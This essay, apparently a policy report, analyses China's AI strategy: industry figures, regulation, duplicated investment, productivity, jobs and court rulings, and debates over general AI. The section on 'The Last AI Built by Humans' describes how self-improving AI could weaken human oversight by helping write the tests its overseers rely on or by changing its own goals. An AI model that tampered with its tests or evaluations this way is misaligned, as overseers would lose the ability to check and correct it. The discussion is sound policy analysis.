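The best breakdown of the AI industry's output comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Its figures, reported in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2t yuan in 2025, up 40%* (2026), show that applications made up 55% of the industry in 2025 and grew by 22%. Infrastructure made up 38% and grew by 59%, while models and software frameworks made up only 7% but almost tripled. These growth rates imply that the share of applications fell from about 63% in 2024. So in the year the government launched AI Plus, the business of building AI grew much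 faster than the business of applying it. This might be a normal first stage, since firms need computing power before they can run anything on it, but a diffusion strategy should eventually produce a different pattern.

Robots are at an even earlier stage. Chinese companies now offer more than 400 humanoid models, but Graylin estimates that Unitree, one of the best-known makers, produced only about 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids in 2025. Workers still do about 80% of its assembly by hand.

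Officials expect AI-related industries to exceed 10 trillion yuan in 2030, according to China Daily's *15th Five-Year Plan*. The State Council set the same figure in 2017. None of these figures measures total factor productivity, which is Xi's own test. Economists disagree about how much AI will raise that productivity and how AI will affect jobs and surplus capacity.

### Correcting harms as they appear

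Chinese policymakers largely see AI as a powerful but governable technology, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary on his July speech, *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), adds that a horse without reins could turn wild and escape its rider.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, described to DigiChina two ways that officials regulate AI. Under "trigger-based" regulation, they let a technology spread and step in quickly once a concrete danger emerges. Under "sandbox" regulation, they act first, setting up limited areas where companies can test something that existing law does not allow. Driverless taxis needed a sandbox, and Zhang counts more than 20 Chinese cities that have the taxis, compared with six American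 cities that have commercial services.

In *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao (2025), a researcher at Fudan University, argues that developers should build in safety from the design stage, regulators should adjust their oversight to the risk, and operators should keep monitoring systems in use. He cites the 2023 rules on generative AI as evidence that China can write rules while the technology advances.

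Some evidence supports this view. Regulators issued the rules protecting food couriers within about a year of the exposé that prompted them, and the 2023 rules did not stop DeepSeek from building a model near the world's best. But Zhang also argues that sudden interventions can frighten investors, as the crackdown on technology companies did.

A more basic limit is that the approach works only when officials can see a harm and undo it. They can relax couriers' deadlines or suspend a faulty taxi service, but they might have no time to respond if an AI system escaped human control. Yao's version handles this risk better than the trigger-based one because it doesn't wait for harm to occur, but it depends on tests that can find the danger in advance.

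Supporters reply that waiting is also dangerous. The scientist and educator Gong Ke said in Caixin's *对话龚克* (2026) that "not developing is the greatest insecurity". The word he used, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so his remark covers accidents as well as hostile threats. Gong wants engineers to build ethical rules into their designs, but he thinks it would be a mistake to delay development until AI is absolutely safe.

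Chen Gang, the Party secretary of Guangxi, a region bordering Vietnam, made a similar case to ministers from Southeast Asia in September 2026. He argued that risk was no reason to give up AI, and that countries had to learn to use both the accelerator and the brake. The meeting adopted the first of these claims as one of its five points of agreement, according to iFeng's *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既‘踩油门’又‘踩刹车’* (2026). His argument is a good answer to the few people who want to abandon AI, but it doesn't address the harder question of how fast to develop it.

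### Growth for its own sake and growth for power

Some supporters mainly want AI to make China richer. The economist Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy, told Xinhua that AI should spread first in mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics, where companies can measure the returns. He wants schools, hospitals and government offices to move more slowly and warns against putting concepts before results. Chen's plan for Guangxi is also commercial, with the region adapting technology from Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou and selling it to Southeast Asia. Among executives, Wang Xingxing has said that he builds humanoids because it makes money.

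Others value growth because it makes the country strong. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces this idea to Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978 and treated science and technology as the way to modernize farming, industry and defence. In his speech on new quality productive forces, Xi demands an industrial system that is "autonomous" and "controllable", and the Five-Year Plan refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition".

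Many people value AI for both growth and national power. In China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), experts and executives praised AI Plus both for creating new sources of growth and for strengthening China's position as a global innovation power. The two aims conflict when pursuing one means giving up some of the other. For example, the finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, as Sun told DigiChina. A buyer would then treat a Chinese server priced at 120,000 yuan as if it cost 96,000, and choose it over an equally good foreign one at 100,000. Someone interested only in growth would object to paying the extra 20,000 yuan, while someone interested in power would see it as the cost of independence. American export controls have narrowed this disagreement, because a factory that cannot replace its foreign chips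 loses output as well as independence.

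## Doubts about investment, productivity and jobs

Some well-placed economists and scientists in China doubt parts of this case, though few of them oppose AI itself. Several advise the government or run major university institutes. They object that too many places are investing in the same things, that the promised productivity gains have yet to appear, and that workers may lose out while others benefit. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects many of their statements.

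### Duplicated investment

China already has overcapacity in solar panels and electric vehicles, meaning it can make more than buyers need. Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, fears more of it, and warned in 2025 that local governments were "blindly supporting" emerging industries with tax breaks and direct investment. Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, saw no need for every province and city to build the same AI projects, and thought the result could be "overcapacity and a tangle of bad debts".

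In November 2023, Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the repeated development of new large models a "tremendous waste of social resources". He wanted developers to build many applications on a few large models instead. Baidu had a large model of its own to sell, so it would have benefited from fewer competitors.

At a conference on urban development in July 2025, Xi complained that new local projects were always in AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" he asked. According to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025), the remark reflected growing concern about deflation at home and trade tensions abroad.

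Yet local officials were largely doing what Beijing had asked. Three months earlier, in a speech that CSET translated, Xi had told the Politburo to build more computing power and integrate AI with industry. He also asked for "overall plans", but a province can't make a national plan and can only decide whether to build.

Building a new data centre is usually the safest decision for a local leader. It counts as investment in the year it is built, creates construction jobs and shows superiors that the province is following national policy. Debts and empty server halls come later, often after the leader has moved to another post. Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Xi criticized officials who push hasty development and don't stay to face the consequences.

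A province gains little by holding back unless others do the same. Suppose customers need five large computing centres and twenty provinces each plan one. If one province drops out, nineteen remain, and it has given up the jobs and tax revenue without ending the glut. Dropping out can also be embarrassing. Wang Yong of Peking University observed that some local governments think sticking with traditional industries makes them look outdated, and Guangxi's Party secretary said the region "cannot be absent" from AI.

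In September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment found that investors were less confident about Chinese AI than the leadership was. That leaves more of the spending to the state, with fewer private investors who might stop the weakest projects by refusing to fund them. Singer notes that local governments are short of cash. Unless they coordinate, he expects waste from "involution", the Chinese term for competition so intense that everyone works harder and hardly anyone gains.

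Defenders of the investment can accept much of this. The economist Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences is worried about AI's effect on jobs. In *人工智能如何对标高质量发展目标？* (2026), he argues that disruptive technologies inevitably bring bubbles and even financial risk, but that China should not hold back for fear of them. He wants policy to steer investment towards the highest-priority industries, and he wants a working market to choose among technologies.

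DeepSeek is the best example for this side. It was a little-known newcomer when Li complained about redundant models, and a planner choosing a handful of firms to build models would probably have passed it over. The example does little to support the provinces' case, though. DeepSeek spent private money and had to compete, whereas a local government can keep a failing company alive for years because it owns shares in it or needs its taxes.

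Beijing's own answer is to divide the work among regions. In its October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment, the State Council encouraged eastern regions to develop the core AI industry and steered central and western ones towards supporting work such as labelling data and making smart devices. But Chongqing, in the west, has a large target for its own core AI industry. If Chongqing and places like it keep such targets, Xi's question will still largely apply.

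Comparing the results of AI investment in different places could settle the dispute. If investment in latecomer provinces raises the productivity of local firms about as much as it does in Beijing or Shenzhen, and the new jobs outlast the subsidies, the duplication was justified as a way to spread the technology. If the computing centres stand idle and the jobs disappear when the subsidies end, Pan and Tan are right.

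### Growth without productivity

Even well-placed investment might do little for productivity. Wu Xiaoying, an economics professor at Peking University, describes AI as a new case of the Solow paradox. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to Fu, Wu argues that heavy investment in AI has likewise not shown up as higher productivity across the economy.

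The Tencent Research Institute argued in September 2025 that investment accounted for much of the GDP growth linked to AI. A new data centre adds to GDP when it is built, whether or not anyone finds a good use for it later. Its effect on productivity depends on what its users produce.

An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how similar the two kinds of growth can look:

- **Growth from building AI.** A sector makes up 1% of GDP and grows by 20% a year. It directly adds 1% × 20%, or about 0.2 percentage points, to annual GDP growth.
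- **Growth from using AI.** Sectors that make up 40% of GDP become 5% more productive over ten years. This adds 40% × 5%, or 2%, to GDP over the decade, which is also about 0.2 points a year.

Expansion of the AI sector and a rise in productivity look the same in GDP growth figures, but their later effects differ. If the AI sector stops expanding and stays the same size, its contribution to growth drops to zero. The productivity gain lasts, because two-fifths of the economy can go on producing 5% more with the same labour and capital.

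Both contributions are also small compared with the growth China needs. In *拥抱人工智能，必须投资于人* ("To embrace AI, invest in people") (2026), Cai estimates that growth of about 4.4% to 4.8% a year over the next five years would keep China on track for its 2035 target. An extra 0.2 percentage points is about a twentieth of that. For AI to add a full percentage point a year by the second route, productivity in those sectors would have to rise by 25% in ten years instead of 5%.

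China's figures are fairly close to the first case. The core AI industry grew by about 40% in 2025, an increase equal to roughly 0.25% of GDP. It probably added less than that to GDP, because an industry's size usually includes goods and services bought from other firms, which GDP counts elsewhere. Infrastructure also grew much faster than applications that year, consistent with the Tencent institute's argument.

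Supporters reply that it is too early to judge. The American economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a major technology first lowers measured productivity, or leaves it flat, while firms pay to reorganize and retrain, and the gains come years later. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, nearly a decade after Solow's remark. Zhang Bin of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences also sees great potential in AI, according to China Youth Daily's *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026), but expects little improvement in the short to medium term because firms must first invest in much else besides AI.

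Ekkehard Ernst, chief macroeconomist at the International Labour Organization, told the same newspaper why gains on single tasks often fail to "add up" across a company. Firms are still changing their procedures, people have to check AI's work for invented facts, and the tasks AI can do may fill only part of the day. In his example, a software engineer may spend a third of the time writing code. If AI doubles the speed of coding, it frees a sixth of the working week, allowing at most about 20% more output. That limit will rise if AI agents also take over planning and checking.

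Cai thinks the paradox arises mostly because AI benefits some firms much more than others. Small and micro businesses make up more than 90% of Chinese firms. If they can't use AI well, the national figures may look flat even while the leading companies advance quickly. He proposes helping the firms that lag behind, whereas Wu's argument gives more reason to doubt that so much investment is justified.

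Supporters of the J-curve can explain away poor results indefinitely unless they say when the gains should appear. Researchers could already compare total factor productivity at larger manufacturers that use AI and at similar firms that don't. They would need to track it before and after adoption, since efficient firms may adopt AI sooner. If adopters have gained no lead by about 2030, and growth weakens once data-centre construction slows, Wu's doubts will look justified. A lead confined to the largest companies would support Cai, and one that spread to small firms would support the advocates of AI Plus.

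### Jobs, wages and inequality

Cai argues that firms can cut staff long before the economy becomes more efficient, so AI could replace large numbers of workers even if it barely raises productivity. A company that automates one step in a process saves on wages at once, while the rest of the process may be no faster. In the worst case, he told a conference in October 2026, lost jobs and slow wage growth during the low part of the J-curve would weaken spending enough to hurt productivity, according to Yicai's *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期* (2026).

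He explains the danger through the definition of labour productivity, which is output divided by labour. A firm can raise it by employing fewer workers or by producing more. Cutting workers may be sensible for each firm, but if all firms do it, jobs disappear across the economy. Raising output helps only if someone buys the extra goods, and Chinese demand is already weak. The growth strategy therefore depends on workers having money to spend.

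Other economists focus on who receives the gains. Nie Huihua of Renmin University in Beijing argues that adopting AI benefits business owners, not workers. Huang Yiping of Peking University points to Samsung factories that run with hardly any people, and fears that workers may be unable to earn a stable income.

Incomes in China are already unequal. Cai puts the country's Gini coefficient for disposable income, which is income after taxes and benefits, at about 0.465 on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person receives everything). Rich countries have a similar coefficient before taxes and benefits, which lower it by about 0.1.

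AI may also affect different workers from those displaced by earlier machines. It has begun with relatively skilled work such as programming, and Cai expects people who lose these jobs to move into less productive ones. Young people are exposed because AI can do much of what a beginner can. Older workers are at risk because their experience loses value quickly and many find new tools hard to learn.

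Officials answer that AI also creates jobs. China added 72 new occupations to its official list in five years, including AI trainer, and has announced 11 more since the start of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026). The recruitment platform Maimai recorded a 789% rise in new AI-related job postings in the first seven months of the year. The percentage is hard to interpret without the starting number, and not every posting leads to a hire. It also doesn't show that a laid-off customer service worker could get one of the jobs.

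Cai does not think AI has caused a marked employment shock in China so far. In June 2026 he told China Economic Net that AI was not the biggest source of pressure on jobs. He calls the present a "brief quiet period". Hiring of junior programmers has fallen, and some employers are waiting to see what happens before they hire or fire. He wants the government to use this period to prepare.

### Dismissal because of AI

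Courts have already had to decide who bears the cost when AI takes over a job. The best-known case concerns a man surnamed Zhou, who worked for a technology company in Hangzhou, checking sentences written by language models. The company decided that AI could do his job, offered him another post and tried to cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. When he refused, it dismissed him.

An arbitration panel backed Zhou, and two courts agreed. On 28 April 2026 the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case as a model for others. Chen and Qin explain in *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* that an employer may end a contract if an "objective major change" has made it impossible to carry out. Beijing's guidelines describe this as an unforeseeable change outside the employer's control, such as a natural disaster or a change in government policy.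 The Hangzhou court reasoned that a company chooses to adopt AI to stay competitive, so adopting it does not automatically qualify. The court also found that a job at 40% less pay was not a reasonable alternative.

Beijing's labour bureau had publicized a similar arbitration decision in December 2025, in favour of a map-data collector whose employer had switched to automated collection. In Guangzhou, a court ordered a graphic designer's employer to pay him 35,000 yuan on top of the 41,000 yuan in severance that the designer, surnamed Wei, had already received.

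These decisions make it more expensive to dismiss someone for being replaceable. They don't prevent a company from leaving posts empty when people resign or from hiring fewer graduates, and they might even encourage this, since a person who was never hired can't sue. Cai told China Economic Net in June that it was hard to force companies to stop cost-cutting layoffs. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) that the state lacks the capacity and "frankly, the interest" to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

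### The job market in 2026

Official figures so far fit Cai's quiet period. Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) puts average urban unemployment at 5.2% for the first ten months of the year, the same as in 2025. The picture differs sharply by age:

| Age group | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24, excluding students | 18.9% | 17.2% |
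| 25 to 29, excluding students | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| 30 to 59, excluding students | 3.9% | 3.9% |

The August figures come from *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) and the October figures from *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (钛媒体, 2026). The youth rate in August 2026 matched the 18.9% of August 2025, the highest since the current method of counting began, though a summer peak is normal because graduates enter the job market then. After a year of rapid AI adoption, the rate was still high but had not exceeded its previous peak.

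Much of what worries Cai would not show up in unemployment rates, because a programmer who loses a job and becomes a delivery rider still counts as employed. He suggests comparing the number of new urban jobs the government reports each year with the actual rise in urban employment. In a hypothetical year when officials reported 12 million new jobs but urban employment rose by only 4 million, about 8 million jobs would have disappeared. He finds that this gap has widened over the past decade or so, though it reflects changes in industry as well as automation.

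### Protection without "welfarism"

The government spent much of 2026 drawing up a response. In June the State Council issued a five-year plan for an "employment-first" strategy, and in July four agencies promised a system for assessing AI's effect on jobs. The most detailed measures are the 18 tasks in the State Council's October guidelines, the same document that told local governments to be prudent in labour-intensive industries. They include:

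- using AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous
- assessing the risk to jobs when officials review certain AI projects
- a "buffer period", in which firms warn affected workers early and help them find other work
- a special survey of AI's effects on employment
- adding AI to the government's plans for dealing with mass unemployment.

Much of this depends on goodwill, because the guidelines "encourage" companies to try the buffer period and set no minimum length for it. Local leaders also have to balance caution with AI Plus, whose adoption targets are easier to measure. Friedman doubts that a government can try to dominate these industries and then object when companies use the technology to replace people.

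Several scholars want stronger protection for people who lose their jobs. In 2025, Li Tao of Beijing Normal University argued in the Party journal *Qiushi* for an employment-first strategy that could improve unemployment insurance and pensions. A Renmin University professor writing in *China Education Daily* in November 2026 proposed income support for people moving between jobs, and warned that unchecked replacement of workers would cause more unemployment than society could bear. Cai wants benefits that cover everyone and public investment in care for children and older people. Such care would create jobs, and AI could do some of its dirty and tedious tasks.

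These proposals conflict with Xi's dislike of Western-style "welfarism", which he has criticized for making people lazy. Fu infers that the leadership may be reluctant to adopt the social reforms needed to cushion job losses. The October guidelines partly support this inference. They offer training, job placement and easier access to social insurance for gig workers, but provide unemployment benefits only under existing rules. However, Yicai's *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (2026) reports that an NDRC official spoke in November of "universal" social security as part of the response to AI.

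Cai has a good reply to the worry about laziness. Withholding support from people who could work makes sense if officials can identify them. He argues that AI will make it harder to tell whether someone is out of work for personal reasons or because of a shock to the whole economy, so the safest course is to cover everybody. He also presents much of this spending as "investing in people", a phrase the October guidelines also use. The leadership may accept this framing more easily than a call for more welfare.

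The special survey could settle much of the argument over jobs if it follows the same workers for several years and the government publishes the results. The most useful findings would be how much displaced workers earn two or three years later, and whether graduate hiring falls faster in occupations where AI can do the work. If most displaced workers regain their old pay and new jobs appear for beginners, training and job placement may be enough. If output per worker rises while wages fall as a share of national income, Nie and Huang would be right about who gains, and better training alone would not reverse the fall in wages' share.

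## Disagreement over general AI and how to reach it

People who agree that AI should drive growth can still disagree about general AI. Deciding how to use scarce chips requires a view on whether machines will soon match people at most intellectual work, whereas putting today's models into factories and clinics does not. A laboratory with 10,000 chips could spend three months training a more capable model, or it could run agents for mines and hospitals. The new model may be worth far more than anything the agents earn if general AI is a few years away, but training it may waste time and money if general AI is decades away.

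Some Chinese developers expect to reach general AI by building on large language models, but some of the country's most senior scientists think these models are the wrong foundation. Large language models are the best-known AI systems, and they learn mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text.

### Laboratories that aim at general AI

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese company pursuing general AI. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke privately to investors in May 2026, and that a leaked transcript showed he was devoted to building it. These remarks are better evidence of his aims than a public speech would be, because he was not addressing officials or the press, though founders have reasons to sound ambitious in front of investors. Liang has said that DeepSeek is betting on three routes: mathematics and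 code, natural language, and "multimodal" models that handle images and other inputs as well as text.

Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, also names general AI as a goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that other Chinese laboratories talk on earnings calls about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for taking these ambitions so seriously. He thinks the laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can let the Americans solve the hard problems of control and security and then build on the results.

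Z.ai, also called Zhipu, has been more public about its aims. In January 2026 it and Tsinghua University hosted AGI-Next, a summit where leading researchers from Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. In November Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, identified recursive self-improvement as a critical path to general AI. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reports that Tang also warned of new risks to human oversight.

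Tang had earlier emphasised instead that human-level AI had to be "embodied in the world", according to *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He thought larger models would keep improving but that size alone did not guarantee general AI. The two positions are compatible, and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has combined them. In an interview, he described a model with "hands and feet" that acts on the world, observes the result and modifies itself. He gave the interview shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public, when a grand vision was commercially useful.

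Other organizations do similar work without mentioning recursive self-improvement. Qian gives two examples in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, built a system that feeds records of its own work back into training, and reported that it had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company with a reputation for caring only about products, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think either organization was hiding anything, because automating programming is useful whatever a company believes about general AI. But an outsider who searched their statements for the term would have missed this work.

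Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Luo Fuli, who leads model development at the phone and car maker Xiaomi, told officials and investors in March that she expected "self-evolution" to be the field's main trend over the next twelve months.

### *The Last AI Built by Humans*

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, published on 10 September 2026, is the fullest Chinese treatment of AI that builds its own successors. It sets out a roadmap towards such AI and was written by thirty-five researchers from institutions including Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that the researchers hope self-improvement could offset the rising financial cost and computing demands of advanced models, which matters a good deal because China is short of chips.

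Wang Lingyi's *递归自我改进：AI 已经走到了哪一步？* (2026), a Chinese review of research on recursive self-improvement, sets two conditions for calling AI self-improving. The change must last beyond the task, and the improved system must take part in the next round of improvement. Using AI in research is not enough on its own. A model that answers better because it thinks for longer meets neither condition, since it is the same model the next time someone uses it.

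The September paper divides self-improvement into five levels by how much of the process the AI controls. The descriptions below follow The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) and ifeng's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). The examples are invented and concern a model that is bad at geometry.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an upgrade that people designed | Engineers notice the weakness and write a training plan, which the model carries out |
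| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them | The model notices its poor geometry scores and picks a remedy |
| 3 | Decides what experience it needs next | It sets itself a series of harder geometry problems |
| 4 | Turns feedback from real use into lasting changes | It learns from architects' corrections after its release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself | It invents a better way of finding and testing remedies, and its successor uses that |

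The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels, placing 75.4% (about 370) at Levels 1 and 2 and only 5.9% (about 29) at Level 5. The Level 5 papers do not show that the kind of AI most people would fear already exists, because the levels measure who controls the process, not how powerful the result is. A small program that rewrites its own search method could count as Level 5 and do nothing important, while a large laboratory that automates thousands of Level 1 tasks could speed up AI development considerably. The Rundown AI notes that nobody has yet found a way to sustain the gains from one generation of models to the next.

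The researchers see programming as the clearest route because software tests give quick feedback. If an AI changes its training code, tests can show within minutes whether the code still runs. Feedback is slower and more expensive to get in robotics, medicine and laboratory science. Even in programming, passing a test only helps if the test measures real improvement.

In the paper's account, people can still oversee the AI at Level 5 by setting its objectives, protecting the tests from interference, controlling access to resources and vetoing a release. ifeng also describes a more radical end point, at which the AI proposes its own goals and changes how it evaluates success. A veto would then be much less useful, because the people using it would have to rely on tests that the AI had helped to write.

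Economic Observer's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), a commentary published two months before the paper, proposes a different five-tier scale, with legal duties attached. Ordinary research assistance would need no new rules. A system that optimizes towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and one that forms its own hypotheses would also face resource limits and compulsory outside tests. A system that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The commentary would ban the unsupervised development of fully self-improving systems. It would also prevent any one system from proposing, making and approving the same change. This scale is more practical for a regulator than the paper's levels, although a company would have good reason to place its system in a lower tier.

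Other Chinese commentators think recursive self-improvement (RSI) is oversold. A researcher interviewed in TMTPOST's *RSI概念过热，一线学者：有炒作成分*, published in late September, called it partly hype. ifeng accepts that the technical progress is real but describes the alarm as a business, in which companies warn of dangerous AI and then ask for more chips and capital to defend against it. It adds that judging whether a failed experiment is worth pursuing is much harder to automate than improving a piece of code.

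### Scientists who doubt language models

Zhu Songchun has made the most direct attack on language models. He directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which he founded on the premise that such models are a dead end. Hannas and colleagues quote him comparing China's achievements with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zhu argues that the models lack an architecture for thought, cannot reason causally or mathematically, and have no values of their own, and that making them bigger will not fix these problems.

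His alternative would be "value-driven" rather than "data-driven". It would have to handle tasks nobody defined in advance, set tasks for itself, and hold values that guide what it explores and learns. His institute's test for general AI measures values as well as vision, language, movement and learning. Hannas and colleagues point out that this would also suit the Party, which could hope for an AI with socialist values built in rather than one that needs constant correction.

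Other scientists want to copy the brain more closely. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences works with "spiking" neural networks, whose artificial neurons communicate through timed pulses, somewhat as real neurons do. Xu Bo and Pu Muming, also at the academy, want to use learning rules from biology to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, which traces an error back through the network to adjust its connections. They think the biological rules could cut the cost of computing.

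A larger group wants AI to learn from the physical world. Some of its members favour *world models*, which predict how an action will change the surroundings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expected these to emerge in 2026 as the main path to general AI. Others emphasize *embodied AI*, which acts through a robot or another machine. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua describes a progression from models that interact with people through language, to agents that interact with the virtual world, to embodied systems that interact with the physical one. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also considers embodiment crucial but expects large models to remain the core.

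Mei Hong and Sun Weimin make a narrower complaint. Fu reports that Mei, a former president of the China Computer Federation, told audiences that enthusiasts exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. Sun, chief engineer of the CAC, the internet regulator, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. Both views are compatible with expecting language models to lead to general AI eventually.

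Fu calls scepticism about language models the prevailing consensus among Chinese experts, but the survey behind this claim dates from March 2023, before Chinese companies had released chatbots. Hannas and colleagues make the weaker claim that sceptics are an "influential part" of the AI community. Besides collecting statements, they searched for research papers written mainly by Chinese scientists since 2021, examined 63 and listed 24 that addressed weaknesses of language models. Several of the 24 try to improve the models, for example by adapting them to specialist subjects or reducing the resources needed to adjust them. The papers show that Chinese scientists know the faults of language models, as researchers everywhere do, but not that they want to abandon the approach.

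### How the criticisms look after 2026

Language models now reason well enough to do original mathematics, and have solved major open problems in the subject. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Americans treat each new solution as a possible sign that general AI is close. As recently as early 2025, Hannas and colleagues saw no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from ever better prediction of the next word. They thought the models might be adequate for cover letters, travel plans and school essays.

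Sun's remark about production tools no longer fits software well. Besides MiniMax's 80%, Wang Lingyi reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code. However, people remain closely involved, and only 11.9% of code changes at Google went through with little human interaction. Sun still has a point about manufacturing, since most of China's larger manufacturers had not adopted AI by the end of 2026.

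Zhu's central claim is harder to judge because he worded it narrowly. He said that *expanding the parameters* of existing models would not produce general AI, and much of the recent progress has come from other changes. Wang Lingyi describes a system called ELITE, which raised a score on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, from 60.0% to 85.6%. It improved the tools, memory and procedures around the underlying model without altering the model itself. Zhu could say this proves that size was never enough. His opponents could answer that the system was still built around a language model, so language models were not a dead end. If a language model with better tools eventually does most intellectual work, Zhu's case for starting again on a different foundation will fail, even though his literal claim about parameters will still hold.

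Some of the critics' other complaints still hold. Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, objected that language models lose old skills when they learn new ones and cannot detect their own errors. ifeng listed the first problem as unsolved in September 2026. Experiments reviewed by Wang Lingyi suggest that checking also remains difficult. In one study of self-improving systems, verification accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost. Wang also reviews a study in which a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own parameters and gained 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems, improving for eight rounds in a row. Smaller models gained nothing from the same method or got worse.

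None of the alternatives has yet produced a general system that rivals the leading language models. Language models have succeeded in mathematics and programming without robot bodies, which counts against the view that reasoning must develop through physical experience. Those successes are much weaker evidence about whether a language model can learn to repair a boiler or look after a frail patient. Embodied AI may well be necessary for that kind of work, and China's plans for robots depend on it.

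The two camps also overlap more than the argument over "paths" suggests. Tang supports both embodiment and recursive self-improvement. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, places embodied interaction at the last stage of general AI, yet researchers from his laboratory helped write a paper that treats programming as the clearest route. Qian argues that Chinese thinking is converging on a slow loop through the physical world. That fairly described many scientists' views, but Tang's statement and the September paper suggest that the faster route through software has gained support.

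### Whether the leadership seeks general AI

Part of the difficulty is that the Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either AI that matches human abilities or "general-purpose AI", which can do many different tasks. CSET chose "general-purpose AI" in one of its translations, reasoning that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system rather than one resembling human thought. Qian thinks this was a safe reading of the term in 2017 but not in the Five-Year Plan of 2026. The new plan mentions general-purpose large models separately, so its drafters seem to have meant something else by 通用人工智能 when they wrote about exploring paths to it.

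Scientists who want general AI have also gained access to the leadership. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi. Zheng uses "general AI" to mean machines that not only process data but also sense their physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what happens. The Five-Year Plan includes "swarm intelligence" and the parallel development of general and industry-specific models. Qian traces both to scientists who had earlier presented them as ways to reach general AI.

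A briefing to the leaders does not show what they decided. At that session, Xi himself called for "self-reliance and self-strengthening" in AI, according to MERICS's *China aims for self-reliance in AI, with Wendy Chang and Antonia Hmaidi*. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as enabling a huge number of industries, and that AI Plus is by far the most important Chinese AI policy of recent years. American laboratories and officials ask whether each new result brings general AI closer, but in Sheehan's account, China's leaders have not made general AI their starting point.

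Some prominent figures openly prefer applications to general AI. Gong Ke, the scientist who called not developing AI "the greatest insecurity", thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more for China than the grand narrative of general AI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says China uses AI to solve practical problems, while Americans pursue general AI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

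Yet the state does pay for research on general AI. In May 2023 the Beijing city government called for "new paths" to it, including embodied and brain-inspired systems, while also supporting large models. According to a CSET report, Wuhan has a programme based on the hope that AI will become general by learning from the whole range of human activity. State-backed laboratories also present their work on general AI as a contribution to AI Plus. An "AI for science" grant might therefore fund the same experiment whether the official who approved it wanted better batteries or a machine that can do any scientist's job.

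Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in general AI but not convinced that everything depends on it. The evidence supports her. Several Chinese laboratories are trying to build general AI as fast as they can, with help from parts of the state, but the leadership has not organized the country around that goal. A decision to take advanced chips from many users and give them to one or two laboratories for training would be strong evidence of a change, unlike another mention of general AI in a plan.

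### General AI without superintelligence

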